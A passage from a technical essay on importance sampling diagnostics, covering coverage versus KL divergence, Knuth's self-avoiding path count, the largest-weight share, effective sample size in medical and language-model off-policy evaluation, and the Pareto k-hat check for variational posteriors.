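| Two outcomes, the rarer having target probability 2% and proposal probability 10⁻⁵⁴ | 10⁵⁴ |

In the last pair, almost every sample misses the rare outcome and gives an estimate of 0.98 for the total. A handful of draws is therefore enough for an error of 2%, but an error of 1% requires drawing the rare outcome. KL is small because it averages the log weight over the target, and only 2% of the target has a large log weight.

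Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, put the relation plainly: coverage gives the whole distribution of the log weight, whereas KL gives only its mean. The mean does limit the tail. If the two distributions can produce the same outcomes, 1/w averages 1 under the target, so KL is also the target's average of log w − 1 + 1/w. That quantity is never negative, and it is at least log M − 1 wherever w is M or more. Hence

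coverage at M ≤ KL / (log M − 1)

At a = 0.2, this inequality guarantees coverage of 1% only at an M of about 10¹⁰⁴. The true level is 20 million.

Chen and colleagues compared KL with coverage on models trained for a graph reasoning task, with the training data's distribution as the target and the model as the proposal. KL improved steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage was also a better predictor than KL of whether a model given many attempts at a problem would succeed at least once. The final KL grew in proportion to output length, while the final coverage stayed the same. Outside controlled tasks like this one, neither quantity can usually be computed, because the data's true probabilities are unknown.

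A developer comparing an optimized model with its base model often has access to both models' probabilities, and can then estimate coverage directly from the share of optimized outputs with a log weight above log M. A sample of a thousand optimized outputs would measure a 1% share to within about 0.3 percentage points, no matter how large the weights are.

### Drawing from the target can be cheaper than measuring its constant

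The analyst often knows the weights only up to a normalizing constant. Estimating that constant is the same problem as estimating the total. Block and Shetty show that producing a draw from the target can be much easier than estimating the constant.

If half of all outcomes pass a filter, seven draws contain at least one pass more than 99% of the time. The unnormalized weight is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the normalizing constant is the pass rate. Any pass is an exact draw from the target, but estimating the pass rate to within 1% of its value takes about 10,000 draws.

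With unequal weights, a simple method is to accept each draw with probability w/M, or with certainty if w is above M. Accepted draws follow the target except where the weights exceed M. Each draw has about a 1/M chance of being accepted, so after about M × log(1/ε) draws, the chance of having accepted none is about ε. This method needs normalized weights. Block and Shetty avoid that requirement with A* sampling, which gives each draw a random arrival time and selects the draw with the smallest ratio of time to weight. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes all the ratios equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

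At a = 0.2 and ε = 1%, sampling takes M × log(1/ε), or about 90 million draws, compared with about 6 billion for estimating the constant. Here ε is the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the target, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Both tasks need acceptable coverage at one level M, but estimation also has to average out the random error from all the smaller weights, which introduces the extra factor of 1/ε.

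Sampling also requires a minimum number of draws. If a method picks one of n draws from the proposal, the probability that its pick falls in a given set is at most n times the proposal's probability of that set. If the target's probability of the set is much higher than that, the method will pick from the set too rarely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) attributes the general lower bound to Block and Polyanskiy. At a = 0.2, the bound means no such method can get within 1% of the target with fewer than about 8 million draws.

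Another way to produce approximate draws from the target is to take n samples from the proposal and pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that the resulting distribution is never further from the proposal, in KL, than the target is. With too few samples, the resulting distribution moves only part of the way to the target.

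### Necessary sample sizes from four divergences

Sanz-Alonso's lower limit on the sample size, which the coin-toss section gave for KL, applies to a class of divergences. For KL, n weights can diverge from equal weights by at most log n, and each of the other divergences has its own maximum. The table gives his bounds for a = 0.2, with the tolerances of 0.1 from his examples. Squared Hellinger distance is the sum, or integral, of the squared differences between the square roots of the two densities.

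| Divergence | Largest value with n weights | Value at a = 0.2 | Necessary number of draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 1 − 1/n | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2 × (1 − 1/√n) | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| KL | log n | 2.39 | 7.3 |
| Chi-square | n − 1 | infinite | no usable bound |

Total variation and Hellinger distance have fixed maximum values, so at these tolerances their bounds never require more than 7 and 110 draws respectively, however far apart the distributions are. Both distances are also symmetric, so they cannot show whether the target or the proposal has the heavier tail. Block and Shetty conclude that limiting either distance does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the total, no matter how large the sample is.

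Sanz-Alonso recommends using chi-square when it is finite, because it gives the larger requirement, and KL when it is not. He shows that a sample with fewer draws than chi-square requires will probably misestimate either the total or the target's average weight. Few analysts want the average weight itself, and it is much harder to estimate than the average of a bounded score, so a sample that falls short of the chi-square requirement may still estimate the average score well. At a = 0.2, the KL requirement of 7.3 draws is correct, but reaching an error of 1% takes more than a billion times as many.

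For problems with infinite variance, Sanz-Alonso also suggests estimating KL from the weights themselves and reporting n/exp(estimated KL) as the effective number of samples. If vᵢ is draw i's share of the total weight, the estimate is the sum of vᵢ × log(n × vᵢ). The estimate never exceeds log n. Phan and colleagues prove that on average it exceeds the true KL by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however heavy the tail. Their numerical search suggests the real limit may be nearer 0.15 nats.

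That guarantee makes a high estimate informative, but it also means that the effective number of samples will look adequate whenever KL is small. At a = 0.2, the effective number must average at least n/22. With a million draws, that is about 46,000, which would normally suggest an error of about half a percent. Yet in more than a third of sets of a million draws, the estimated total is about 6% too low on average.

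## Knuth's lattice paths and the share of the largest weight

The coin tosses and waiting times had known answers, so failed estimates were easy to spot. Usually the analyst has only the sample to go by. In *Coping with Finiteness*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (1976) asked how many paths run along the lines of a 10 × 10 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right without touching any point twice. Nobody then knew how to calculate the exact number in a reasonable time, so he estimated it by importance sampling.

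Knuth built each path one step at a time, choosing with equal probability among the moves that neither returned to a visited point nor led into a trap. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The target is the uniform distribution over all Z paths, so a path's weight is 1/(Z × its probability). Z is unknown, but the weights average 1, so the reciprocals of the probabilities average Z. *On the Importance Sampling of Self-Avoiding Walks* (Bousquet-Mélou, 2011) lists the paths on a 2 × 2 grid, of which two have probability 1/8, six have 1/12 and four have 1/16. Each path adds probability × reciprocal = 1 to the average reciprocal, which is therefore 12, the number of paths.

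On the 2 × 2 grid, the reciprocals differ by at most a factor of two. On the 10 × 10 grid, Knuth's first path had a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²¹, and his second was more than ten billion times as likely. Three of his first five paths had probabilities near 10⁻¹¹, which would suggest about 10¹¹ paths in all, but the five reciprocals averaged about 10²². Their sum was roughly 5 × 10²², of which the first path contributed about a tenth and one other path nearly all the rest. Three of the five paths missed the center of the grid, but the weighted estimate was that almost every path passes through it. Knuth remarked that the best estimates came from "throwing away most of our data".

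From several thousand computer-generated paths, Knuth estimated that there were (1.6 ± 0.3) × 10²⁴ paths, with an average length of 92 ± 5 steps, and that 81 ± 10% of them passed through the center, though he added that he could not really be sure. *Examples Comparing Importance Sampling and the Metropolis Algorithm* (Bassetti and Diaconis, 2006) reports his later comment that the reciprocal of a generated path's probability was usually between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁷. Even 5,000 paths at 10¹⁷ would supply less than a millionth of the total his estimate implies, so a few enormous values determined the answer.

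The exact number is 1,568,758,030,464,750,013,214,100, so Knuth's estimate was only 2% too high. *Self-avoiding walks crossing a square* (Bousquet-Mélou, Guttmann and Jensen, 2008) counts such paths by moving a boundary line across the grid and tallying partial paths by the pattern in which they cross it. It reports that just under 80% of the paths pass through the center. Knuth published the exact average length, about 91.9, in a later addendum.

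### How lucky was Knuth?

Chatterjee and Diaconis, who took up the subject after a question from Knuth, describe the accuracy of Knuth's estimate as mysterious, though reruns make it less so. Bousquet-Mélou repeated the experiment with two groups of 10,000 paths and got 1.78 × 10²⁴ and 1.38 × 10²⁴, which are 13% too high and 12% too low. In *Finite-sample Guarantees for Winsorized Importance Sampling*, Orenstein (2018) ran it 1,000 times with 10,000 paths each and got a mean squared error that corresponds to a typical error of 11%.

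An error of that size implies a chi-square of about 130. With 3,500 paths, the standard error would then be 19%, or 0.3 × 10²⁴, which is the margin Knuth gave. He could expect to land within about 20%, but he was lucky to land within 2%. Because exp(KL) is at most 1 + chi-square, or about 131 here, several thousand paths were far more than exp(KL).

Orenstein also tried a slightly different sampling rule that avoids only visited points, so paths can get trapped and then count as zero. The estimate is still right on average, but with 10,000 paths the mean squared error was about 660 times as large as with the original rule. The typical error was nearly three times the true count.

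Theory gives little help in predicting such differences. For paths that go only up or right, Bassetti and Diaconis found that chi-square grows just as the square root of the grid's side. When paths can also go down, Bousquet-Mélou's formula gives a chi-square of about 3 trillion on a 10 × 10 grid. The KL divergence for these paths is 11.0 nats, so exp(KL) is only about 60,000, but the log weight has a standard deviation of about 6 nats, so a careful analyst would want many more samples than that. Bousquet-Mélou suspects that chi-square grows exponentially with the area of the grid under Knuth's own rule, but she has not proved it.

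The figure of 130 is therefore an estimate from ten million simulated paths. The true value could be higher if even rarer paths have much larger weights.

### Why the estimated variance is a poor guide

The usual check on an importance sampling estimate is to estimate its variance from the same sample:

v = (1/n²) × [f(x₁)²w(x₁)² + … + f(xₙ)²w(xₙ)²] − estimate²/n

The analyst keeps drawing until v falls below some tolerance ε. Theorem 2.1 of Chatterjee and Diaconis shows what is wrong with this rule. For any proposal, any target and any f with ‖f‖ at most 1, there is a sample size n no larger than

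ε⁻² × 2^(1 + ε⁻³)

at which v is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The size n can differ from problem to problem, but the limit depends only on ε. A single draw satisfies the statement trivially, because its v is always zero, but the proof finds an n above 1/ε².

For ε = 0.1 the limit is about 2.14 × 10³⁰³ draws, and the probability is at least 60%. No computer could make that many draws, and Chatterjee and Diaconis don't know whether the limit can be lowered to something reasonable. Some problems need even more draws. With 10,000 coin tosses per sample, exp(KL) is about 10³⁵⁷, so the rule has at least a 60% chance of indicating success while the estimate of the total is almost certainly still close to zero.

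To find a gap in the weights, the proof divides those above 1 into doubling ranges (1 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on). The average weight is only 1, so at least one of the first 1/ε³ or so ranges accounts for no more than about ε³ of that average. Weights above some level t in that range are so rare that a sample of about t/ε² draws contains one with probability at most 3ε. If the sample contains none, v is below ε except with a further probability of at most ε.

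The failure also occurs at ordinary sample sizes. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated up to a million fair-coin draws for their 100-toss example, with f equal to 1, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even where the true error was large. A typical sample of 1,000 draws might contain one run with 65 heads and none with more. That run has a weight of 54, and the total weight is about 170, so the estimate is 0.17 instead of 1. The estimated standard error is 0.06, which puts the true value about 13 standard errors away. The estimated variance is too small because the sample is missing the runs that make the true variance large.

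When an estimate is accurate, v is small, and according to Chatterjee and Diaconis the published defenses of the method establish only this. Analysts usually prefer self-normalized versions of v. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that these have the same flaw but have no proof. They also expect problems with estimates of KL, because any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate can fail along with the estimate it is meant to check.

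### The share of the largest weight

Their alternative is the largest weight in the sample divided by the sum of all the weights:

Q = max(w(x₁), …, w(xₙ)) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)]

The diagnostic q_n is the expected value of Q for samples of size n. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest accepting n as large enough once q_n falls below a threshold such as 0.01. In the sample of 1,000 coin draws above, Q is 54/170, or 32%, so the diagnostic correctly gives a warning.

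Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so the method works even when Z is unknown. Because Q always lies between 0 and 1, averaging it over repeated samples gives a reliable estimate of q_n, whereas a variance estimate can depend on values that almost never occur. With 500 repetitions, the standard error is at most about 0.022. The drawback is that 500 repetitions take 500 times as many draws, which the analyst could instead pool into one much better estimate. A single Q needs no extra draws but varies from sample to sample.

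Chatterjee and Diaconis give a heuristic argument that q_n stays large when n is well below exp(KL). The argument assumes that the log weight under the target is tightly bunched around KL.

1. The largest of n weights is typically near the level a that a single draw from the proposal exceeds with probability 1/n. This level is at most n, so it is also below exp(KL).
2. The other weights are mostly below a. The expected sum of all weights up to a is n times the target's probability of a weight that small.
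3. Such a small weight is a rare event under the target. When a rare event of this kind happens, it usually only just happens, so most of its probability lies at weights close to a.
4. The target's probability of a weight close to a is about a times the proposal's probability of one, which is at most 1/n. The expected sum is therefore at most about n × a/n = a.

The largest weight and the sum are both around a, so the share stays well above zero for any n below the threshold. For the coins with n = 1,000, a corresponds to about 65 heads. The biased coin gives 65 heads or fewer in 16% of runs, and half of those runs have exactly 64 or 65.

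For Knuth's paths, Chatterjee and Diaconis estimated q_n from 31 simulations. It was above 0.2 at 1,000 paths, was becoming small around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000. Orenstein's reruns imply typical errors of 36%, 11% and 4% at those sizes, so the diagnostic followed the true accuracy reasonably well. Knuth's several thousand paths would probably have failed a threshold of 0.01. He would have learned that a few paths still dominated his estimate and that he should draw perhaps ten times as many paths as he had.

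### When a small share is misleading

A small q_n is necessary for an accurate estimate. If ε is now the average absolute error in the estimate of the total, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove for every proposal and target that

q_n ≤ C × max(1/n, log log(1/ε) / log(1/ε))

where C is a fixed constant. The idea is that if one weight regularly made up a sizable share of the total, several such weights would sometimes turn up together and double it, so the average error could not be extremely small. The bound is too weak for practical use. Even for an average error of one in a million, the fraction on the right is 0.19, and C is unspecified and may be large.

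There is no general proof that a small q_n is sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a partial result for models in statistical physics where the proposal and target describe the same system at two temperatures. They assume that no abrupt phase transition, such as water freezing, lies between those temperatures. Then q_n shrinks exponentially with the size of the system if log n is above the KL threshold by a fixed proportion, and does not if log n is below it. This result describes a trend as the system grows and doesn't justify any particular cutoff. Knuth's paths fit the same framework, but it is an open question whether a phase transition separates his two distributions.

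A small q_n is not sufficient in general, as their own counterexample shows. The proposal is uniform over N outcomes. The target gives each of the first N − 1 outcomes probability 1/(2N) and the last one probability (N + 1)/(2N), slightly more than half. The weights are 1/2 for each of the first N − 1 outcomes and (N + 1)/2 for the last.

Take N = 1 million and n = 1,000. The special outcome is missing from 99.9% of samples. In those samples, all the weights are equal, Q is 0.001 and v is exactly zero, but the estimate of the total is 0.5 instead of 1. Averaging over all samples, including the rare ones that contain the special outcome, gives a q_n of about 0.002, which is below the threshold of 0.01. Repeating the simulation 500 times may not reveal the problem either, because there is a 61% chance that the special outcome appears in none of the 500,000 draws.

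The KL rule fails here too, as it did for the waiting times, because the log weight is too widely spread. Under the target, the log weight is either −0.7 or 13.1, with almost equal probability, and exp(KL) is only about 500, half the number of draws in the sample. The heuristic argument for q_n fails for the same reason. Beh, Shadmi and Simatos (2023), in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes*, call a proposal efficient in high dimensions only if q_n and the average relative error of the estimate both tend to zero.

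In this example, an analyst who knows the weights exactly can also check their average, which is 0.5 when it should be close to 1. If the weights are known only up to a constant, as in Knuth's problem, this check is unavailable, and 1,000 equal weights look the same as the weights of a sample drawn from the target.

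## Patient records and the effective sample size

Knuth chose the rule that generated his paths, so he knew each path's probability exactly. Medical researchers have less information when they estimate how patients would have fared under a different treatment policy. A policy here is a rule that gives each available treatment a probability, depending on the patient's condition. Because trying an unproven policy could harm patients, researchers estimate its results from hospital records of what doctors did and what happened next. This is called off-policy evaluation. The doctors' behavior is the proposal, and the new policy is the target.

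Each sample is one patient's whole course of treatment. Its probability is a long product that alternates between the chance of each treatment decision and the chance that the patient then responds as the record shows. A patient's response to a treatment doesn't depend on who chose it, so those factors cancel when we divide the target's probability by the proposal's. (They don't cancel if doctors acted on something that the records omit.) Only the decisions remain:

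weight of a patient = product over decisions of [new policy's probability of the treatment given / doctors' probability of it]

This weight has the same form as the weight of a text, with decisions in place of tokens. A language model assigns a probability to each token, but nobody knows how likely a doctor was to choose a given treatment. Researchers have to estimate that probability by fitting a model of the doctors' behavior, so the weights are also estimates.

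Suppose doctors split evenly between two treatments at each of ten independent decisions, and the new policy picks the first treatment 90% of the time. A patient who received the first treatment every time has a weight of 1.8^10, or about 357. The quantity 1 + chi-square is 1.64 for one decision and about 141 for all ten. If the new policy instead always picks the first treatment, any patient who ever received the second has a weight of zero, and only about one patient in 1,000 has a nonzero weight.

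### From weights to a number of patients

The usual summary of such weights is the effective sample size, or ESS:

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single sample holds all the weight. Any constant factor cancels. Dividing the top and bottom by n² gives

ESS/n = (average weight)² / (average squared weight)

As n grows, the average weight tends to 1 and the average squared weight tends to 1 + chi-square. Together with the inequality 1 + chi-square ≥ exp(KL), this gives

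ESS/n → 1/(1 + chi-square) ≤ exp(−KL)

In the ten-decision example, 1,000 patient records give an effective sample size (ESS) of about 7. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) describes the link between ESS and chi-square as well known and treats a small ESS as a warning that the analyst may need more samples.

The three-outcome model from the first section shows how the formula behaves on a small sample. With 90 As, 9 Bs and one C, the ESS is 19 out of 100, which matches the limit. With 91 As, 9 Bs and no Cs, the ESS is higher, at 51, even though the sample misses a fifth of the target's behavior.

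We can also use the formula to estimate divergence from the ESS. The ratio n/ESS estimates 1 + chi-square, so with unlimited samples, log(n/ESS) would be at least as large as KL in nats. But the ESS is never below 1, so this estimate can't exceed log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 13.8 for a million. When the estimate is near that limit, the true divergence could be any amount larger.

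The reading can also be too low well before it reaches the ceiling. The typical sample of 1,000 fair-coin draws from the last section, with one run of 65 heads and none higher, has an ESS of about 7 and a reading of 5 nats. The true KL is 8.2 nats, and the true log(1 + chi-square) is 14.8. An ESS of 7 out of 1,000 is still a clear warning, but it measures the distance poorly.

The effective sample size (ESS) can also fall to its minimum of 1 in particle filters, which weather forecasters and engineers use to track a changing system. These filters simulate many possible states, called particles, and weight each by how well it fits the latest observations. When each observation multiplies the weight by a factor, the factors compound over many observations just as they do over many decisions. Sanz-Alonso and Wang recount earlier proofs that the largest weight's share tends to 1 unless the number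 of particles grows exponentially with the dimension. Snyder and colleagues (2008), in *Obstacles to High-Dimensional Particle Filtering*, estimated that even a simple Gaussian problem with 200 independent components needs at least 10¹¹ particles. Weather models can have around a billion variables, but Agapiou and colleagues show that the number of particles needed depends instead on an intrinsic dimension, which reflects how much the observations add to what the forecaster already knew. Once one particle holds nearly all the weight, the ESS stays near 1 even if the problem grows further.

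### Stroke patients in South Korea

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated computer-learned policies for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The main data cover 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals from 2018 onward. The policies choose among six treatments at only two points, the acute phase and discharge, which limits how much the weights compound. But the ESS was still only 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee ruled out importance sampling because the ESS fell below 10% of the sample, a common rule-of-thumb minimum.

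Rhee attributes the collapse to how unevenly doctors used the treatments. They gave 59% of patients two antiplatelet drugs and fewer than 2% one antiplatelet drug alone, so when a policy favors a rare treatment, the few patients who received it get enormous weights.

The reported figures also point to a problem that the ESS cannot show, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ESS unchanged. An ESS of 93.6 means that no patient holds more than 1/√93.6, or about 10%, of the total weight. If the largest weight, 9.8 × 10¹⁴, belongs to the same set, the total is at least 9.5 × 10¹⁵ and the average weight is at least 200 billion. With a correct model of the doctors' behavior, the expected average is 1, and by Markov's inequality a sample average that high has a probability of at most one in 200 billion. The fitted model must therefore be badly wrong for some patients. Since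 each patient's weight covers two decisions, the model must have given at least one treatment that a doctor chose a probability below 1 in 30 million.

Even with correct weights, 94 effective patients would be too few for this question. Rhee scores outcomes mainly on a disability scale from 0 to 6, divided by 6, and the patients' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.28. The standard error would be around 0.03, while the improvements under study were around 0.01 or less. An ESS at the 10% threshold, about 4,500 patients, would reduce the standard error to 0.004, which is still large compared with those improvements.

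Rhee used fitted Q evaluation instead. This method fits a model that predicts a patient's eventual outcome from their condition and treatment, assuming the new policy makes all later decisions. It starts with the last decision and works backward, then averages the predictions for the treatments the new policy would choose. It uses no weights, but its predictions for treatments doctors rarely gave are extrapolations. Rhee calls it the least problematic option for these data but doesn't claim it is free of assumptions.

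This method put the new policy 0.0069 ahead of the doctors (p = 0.048), and 0.0101 ahead (p = 0.0002) when the score also penalized early worsening. Rhee then subtracted from each patient's result the part that a separate model could predict from their condition on admission. The advantage fell to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.29). Rhee concludes that the original score had partly measured how ill the patients were to begin with. A high ESS would not have prevented this mistake, because the problem was in the score.

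As a cross-check, Rhee used a doubly robust estimate, which starts from an outcome model's predictions and adds a weighted average of the model's errors. It is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the weights are right. With weights capped at 10, the estimate differed from fitted Q evaluation by 0.055 on the original score, eight times the improvement in question. With the final outcome adjusted for prognosis, the gap was 0.007. That is within Rhee's tolerance of 0.02 but twice the 0.0033 advantage the check was supposed to confirm.

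### Language models that treat sepsis

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight candidates, and a second model, trained on patient outcomes, picks one. Pei and colleagues restrict the language model's output to the 25 valid options, so they can compute the exact probability of each choice and therefore the numerator of every ratio in the weight.

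They tested the policy on the records of 500 intensive-care patients, which averaged nearly ten decisions each. They limited each decision's ratio to between 1/20 and 20. The outcome score runs from −1 for death to 1 for survival, slightly discounted for longer stays.

| Policy | ESS out of 500 | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors, as modeled | 500 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
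| Language model with selection | 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Language model without medical training | 2.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Neural network trained to imitate doctors | 2.5 | −0.48 | 0.58 |
| Random treatment | 1.0 | −1.50 | 0.40 |

The doctors' policy necessarily has an ESS of 500, because the target and the proposal are the same model. Every other policy has an ESS below 3, including the neural network that imitates doctors. That network has the same architecture as the model of the doctors' behavior but a different random start and a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes its choices less varied. Small differences can reduce the ESS this much when they compound over several decisions. If 1 + chi-square is 1.7 for each of ten independent decisions, it is about 200 overall, and the ESS for 500 patients is about 2.5.

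The table also shows how far off a weighted estimate can be at such an ESS. A policy that copies the doctors should score about the same as they do, and it does under fitted Q evaluation, but the doubly robust estimate puts it more than one point lower on a two-point scale. The doubly robust estimate for random treatment, −1.50, is below the lowest score any patient could receive.

Pei and colleagues nevertheless use the doubly robust estimate as their main measure, with fitted Q evaluation as a second opinion. Their policy scores 0.21 higher than the doctors on the main measure, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.30, and the second method also favors their policy. They consider agreement between the two methods more informative than either estimate alone, because the methods tend to fail in different ways. They also acknowledge that both methods use the same outcome predictions, that the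 ESS is very low, and that the intervals leave out the uncertainty from refitting the models. One patient held two-thirds of the final weight, and the intervals come from resampling the same 500 patients, which cannot add the kinds of patient that are missing. Pei and colleagues say that the results are not estimates of treatment effects or of changes in mortality, and that any clinical use would first require a prospective evaluation.

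At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the researchers blended each candidate policy with the doctors' behavior. They used as much of the candidate policy as they could while keeping the ESS to at least 10% of the patients, and each patient's share of the weight to at most about 10%, at every time point in a validation group. The estimated advantage over the doctors was 0.06, and its interval included zero. These limits made the estimates steadier, but the policy they evaluated was closer to the doctors' behavior than the one they had designed.

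### Logged outputs from a language model

A developer with logs from one language model faces the same problem as the hospital researchers. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether such logs are good enough to rank other models. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five systems. The base was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The others were a clone of the base with a different random seed, a larger Llama model, the base with a different system prompt, and a version designed to give bad answers. A cheap judge model scored every response, and more expensive scores from GPT-5 served as the truth. They compared 13 estimators, repeating each setting with 50 random seeds.

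The raw ESS was below 1% of the sample for the three systems that differed from the base. For the clone it was 26%, although it should have been 100%, because a model's weights relative to itself should all equal 1. Landesberg and Narayan blame unreliable log probabilities from the service that ran the models. By the Gaussian formula, errors with a standard deviation of only 1.2 nats over a whole response would be enough to reduce the ESS this much.

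They then stabilized the weights by replacing each with a smoothed value that depends only on the judge's score. This raised the ESS to between 82% and 99%, but the resulting estimates put only 47% of pairs of systems in the right order, slightly worse than guessing. When they instead generated fresh responses from each system and scored them with the cheap judge, calibrated against a sample of the expensive scores, they got 94% of pairs right.

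Some algebra explains why the high ESS didn't help. If every weight were 1, the ESS would be perfect, but the estimate would just be the base model's own average score. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a weighted average can differ from the plain average of the same scores by at most

√(n/ESS − 1) standard deviations

For the deliberately bad system, the stabilized ESS was 85%, so the estimate had to lie within 0.43 standard deviations of the base model's average, however bad the system was. Smoothing cut the typical error from 0.16 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that figure excludes the bad system. Estimates that stay close to the base model's average can be nearly right for systems of similar quality and still be useless for ranking them.

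Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend gates based on overlap. The first defines a region of average log probability per token that contains 90% of the target's own outputs, and requires at least 70% of the logged outputs to fall in it. The clone passed with 80%, while the other three systems failed with between 19% and 49%. The second gate measures the similarity between the two models' distributions of judge scores and requires a value of at least 0.85, where identical distributions have a value of 1.

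To justify the first gate, Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error with two main factors. One is the region's share of the target's outputs divided by the square root of its share of the logged outputs. The other is √(1 + chi-square), calculated inside the region. They report that poor overlap inflated the standard errors by factors of 24 to 61. But the first factor is at most 0.9/√0.19, or about 2, so nearly all of the inflation must come from unequal weights within the region. Those unequal weights were already visible in the raw ESS but not in the stabilized ESS. Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot fully separate this problem from the errors in the log probabilities. They advise generating fresh outputs from the new model whenever possible, which hospital researchers cannot do.

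### Where the formula comes from

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, estimate that thousands of publications use the ESS, and argue that its usual derivation does not justify it. In 1992 the statistician Augustine Kong defined an ideal version, the number of direct samples from the target that would estimate an average as precisely as the n weighted samples do:

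ideal ESS = n × (variance of the direct estimate) / (variance of the self-normalized estimate)

The ideal ESS depends on f, the quantity whose average the analyst wants. Several approximations lead from it to the familiar formula. The analyst first ignores the bias of the self-normalized estimate and uses Neal's large-sample formula for its variance, given in the coin-toss section. The analyst then drops the term that depends on how the weights are related to the squared deviations of f from its average. The remaining variance is (1 + chi-square) times that of the direct estimate, so the ideal ESS becomes n/(1 + chi-square). Finally, the analyst estimates chi-square from the sample. Kong and two co-authors admitted in 1994 that nothing guarantees the dropped term is small.

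The three-outcome model shows how much the dropped term can matter. In large samples, every 100 base outputs are worth 19 direct samples for estimating how often the optimized model gives A, 24 for B and 6 for C. The formula gives 19 in all three cases. It overstates the figure for C because the heavily weighted outputs are the C outputs.

Elvira and colleagues find that the formula can overstate or understate the ideal ESS for estimates of the mean of a standard normal target. When the proposal had the same width as the target but a mean shifted by m, the formula always overstated the ideal ESS, and by more as the shift grew. For large samples, it overstates the ideal ESS by a factor of 1 + m², or 10 when m is 3. When the proposal is centered correctly but wider than the target, the formula can understate the ideal ESS. If the proposal's standard deviation is 1.5, the formula gives an ESS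 of 83 for 100 samples, but those samples estimate the mean as precisely as about 129 drawn directly from the target, because the wider proposal draws more of the extreme values that influence the mean most. Elvira and colleagues conclude that, contrary to a widespread belief, a low ESS does not always mean that importance sampling is failing.

They also object that the formula can never fall below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance. For the waiting times with a = 0.2, chi-square is infinite, but the ESS keeps rising with the number of draws, roughly as n^0.4. The analyst would see a warning only in the falling ratio ESS/n. Resampling also hides problems, because many particle filters replace their weighted particles with equally weighted copies, which resets the ESS to n even if every copy comes from the same particle.

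These criticisms apply to the ESS as a measure of an estimate's accuracy, but the ESS also measures how concentrated the weights are, and that use needs no approximation. If vᵢ is sample i's share of the total weight, then 1/ESS − 1/n is exactly the sum of the squared differences between vᵢ and 1/n. Elvira and colleagues also cite an example from a textbook by Art Owen, in which the weights are fixed in advance and the values are independent with equal variance. The weighted average is then exactly as precise as a plain average of ESS values. Elvira and colleagues call the example far from realistic, since in importance sampling the weights depend on the values they multiply, but it does show that an average becomes less precise when a few weights dominate. Engineers who train a language model on an older copy's outputs use the ESS in this limited sense, as a measure of how concentrated the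 weights are.

For accuracy, Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the absolute value of f before applying the formula. When f marks a single outcome such as C, the result is the number of times that outcome appeared. In the sample of 90 As, 9 Bs and one C, the modified ESS for C is 1, while the standard formula gives 19.

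## Approximate Bayesian posteriors and the Pareto k-hat diagnostic

The hospital researchers used the weights to compute an average, but Bayesian statisticians often examine the weights themselves to test whether one distribution is close enough to another to replace it.

A Bayesian analysis combines a prior distribution over unknown quantities with data to produce a posterior distribution. The usual way to draw from the posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through possible values in many small steps and can take hours. Variational inference is a faster substitute. It searches a simple family of distributions, often Gaussians with independent coordinates, for the member closest to the posterior, which may be an excellent approximation or a useless one.

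To check an approximate posterior, the analyst treats it as the proposal and the true posterior as the target. Drawing from the approximation takes almost no compute, and the posterior density is known up to a constant, so the weights are too. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a formal test based on k-hat, the estimated shape of the weights' upper tail.

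The search itself gives little warning of a poor approximation. It minimizes KL(proposal || target) because it can draw samples only from the proposal, but the number of samples importance sampling needs depends on KL(target || proposal). The search can also compute the first divergence only up to an unknown constant, so even full convergence doesn't show how far the proposal is from the posterior.

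Suppose the posterior over two parameters is Gaussian, with variance 1 for each parameter and a positive correlation ρ between them. The best Gaussian approximation with independent coordinates has variance 1 − ρ² in each, which is too narrow along the diagonal where the parameters rise together.

| Correlation ρ | KL(proposal \|\| target), which the search minimizes | KL(target \|\| proposal) | Tail shape k |
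| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 47 | 0.99 |

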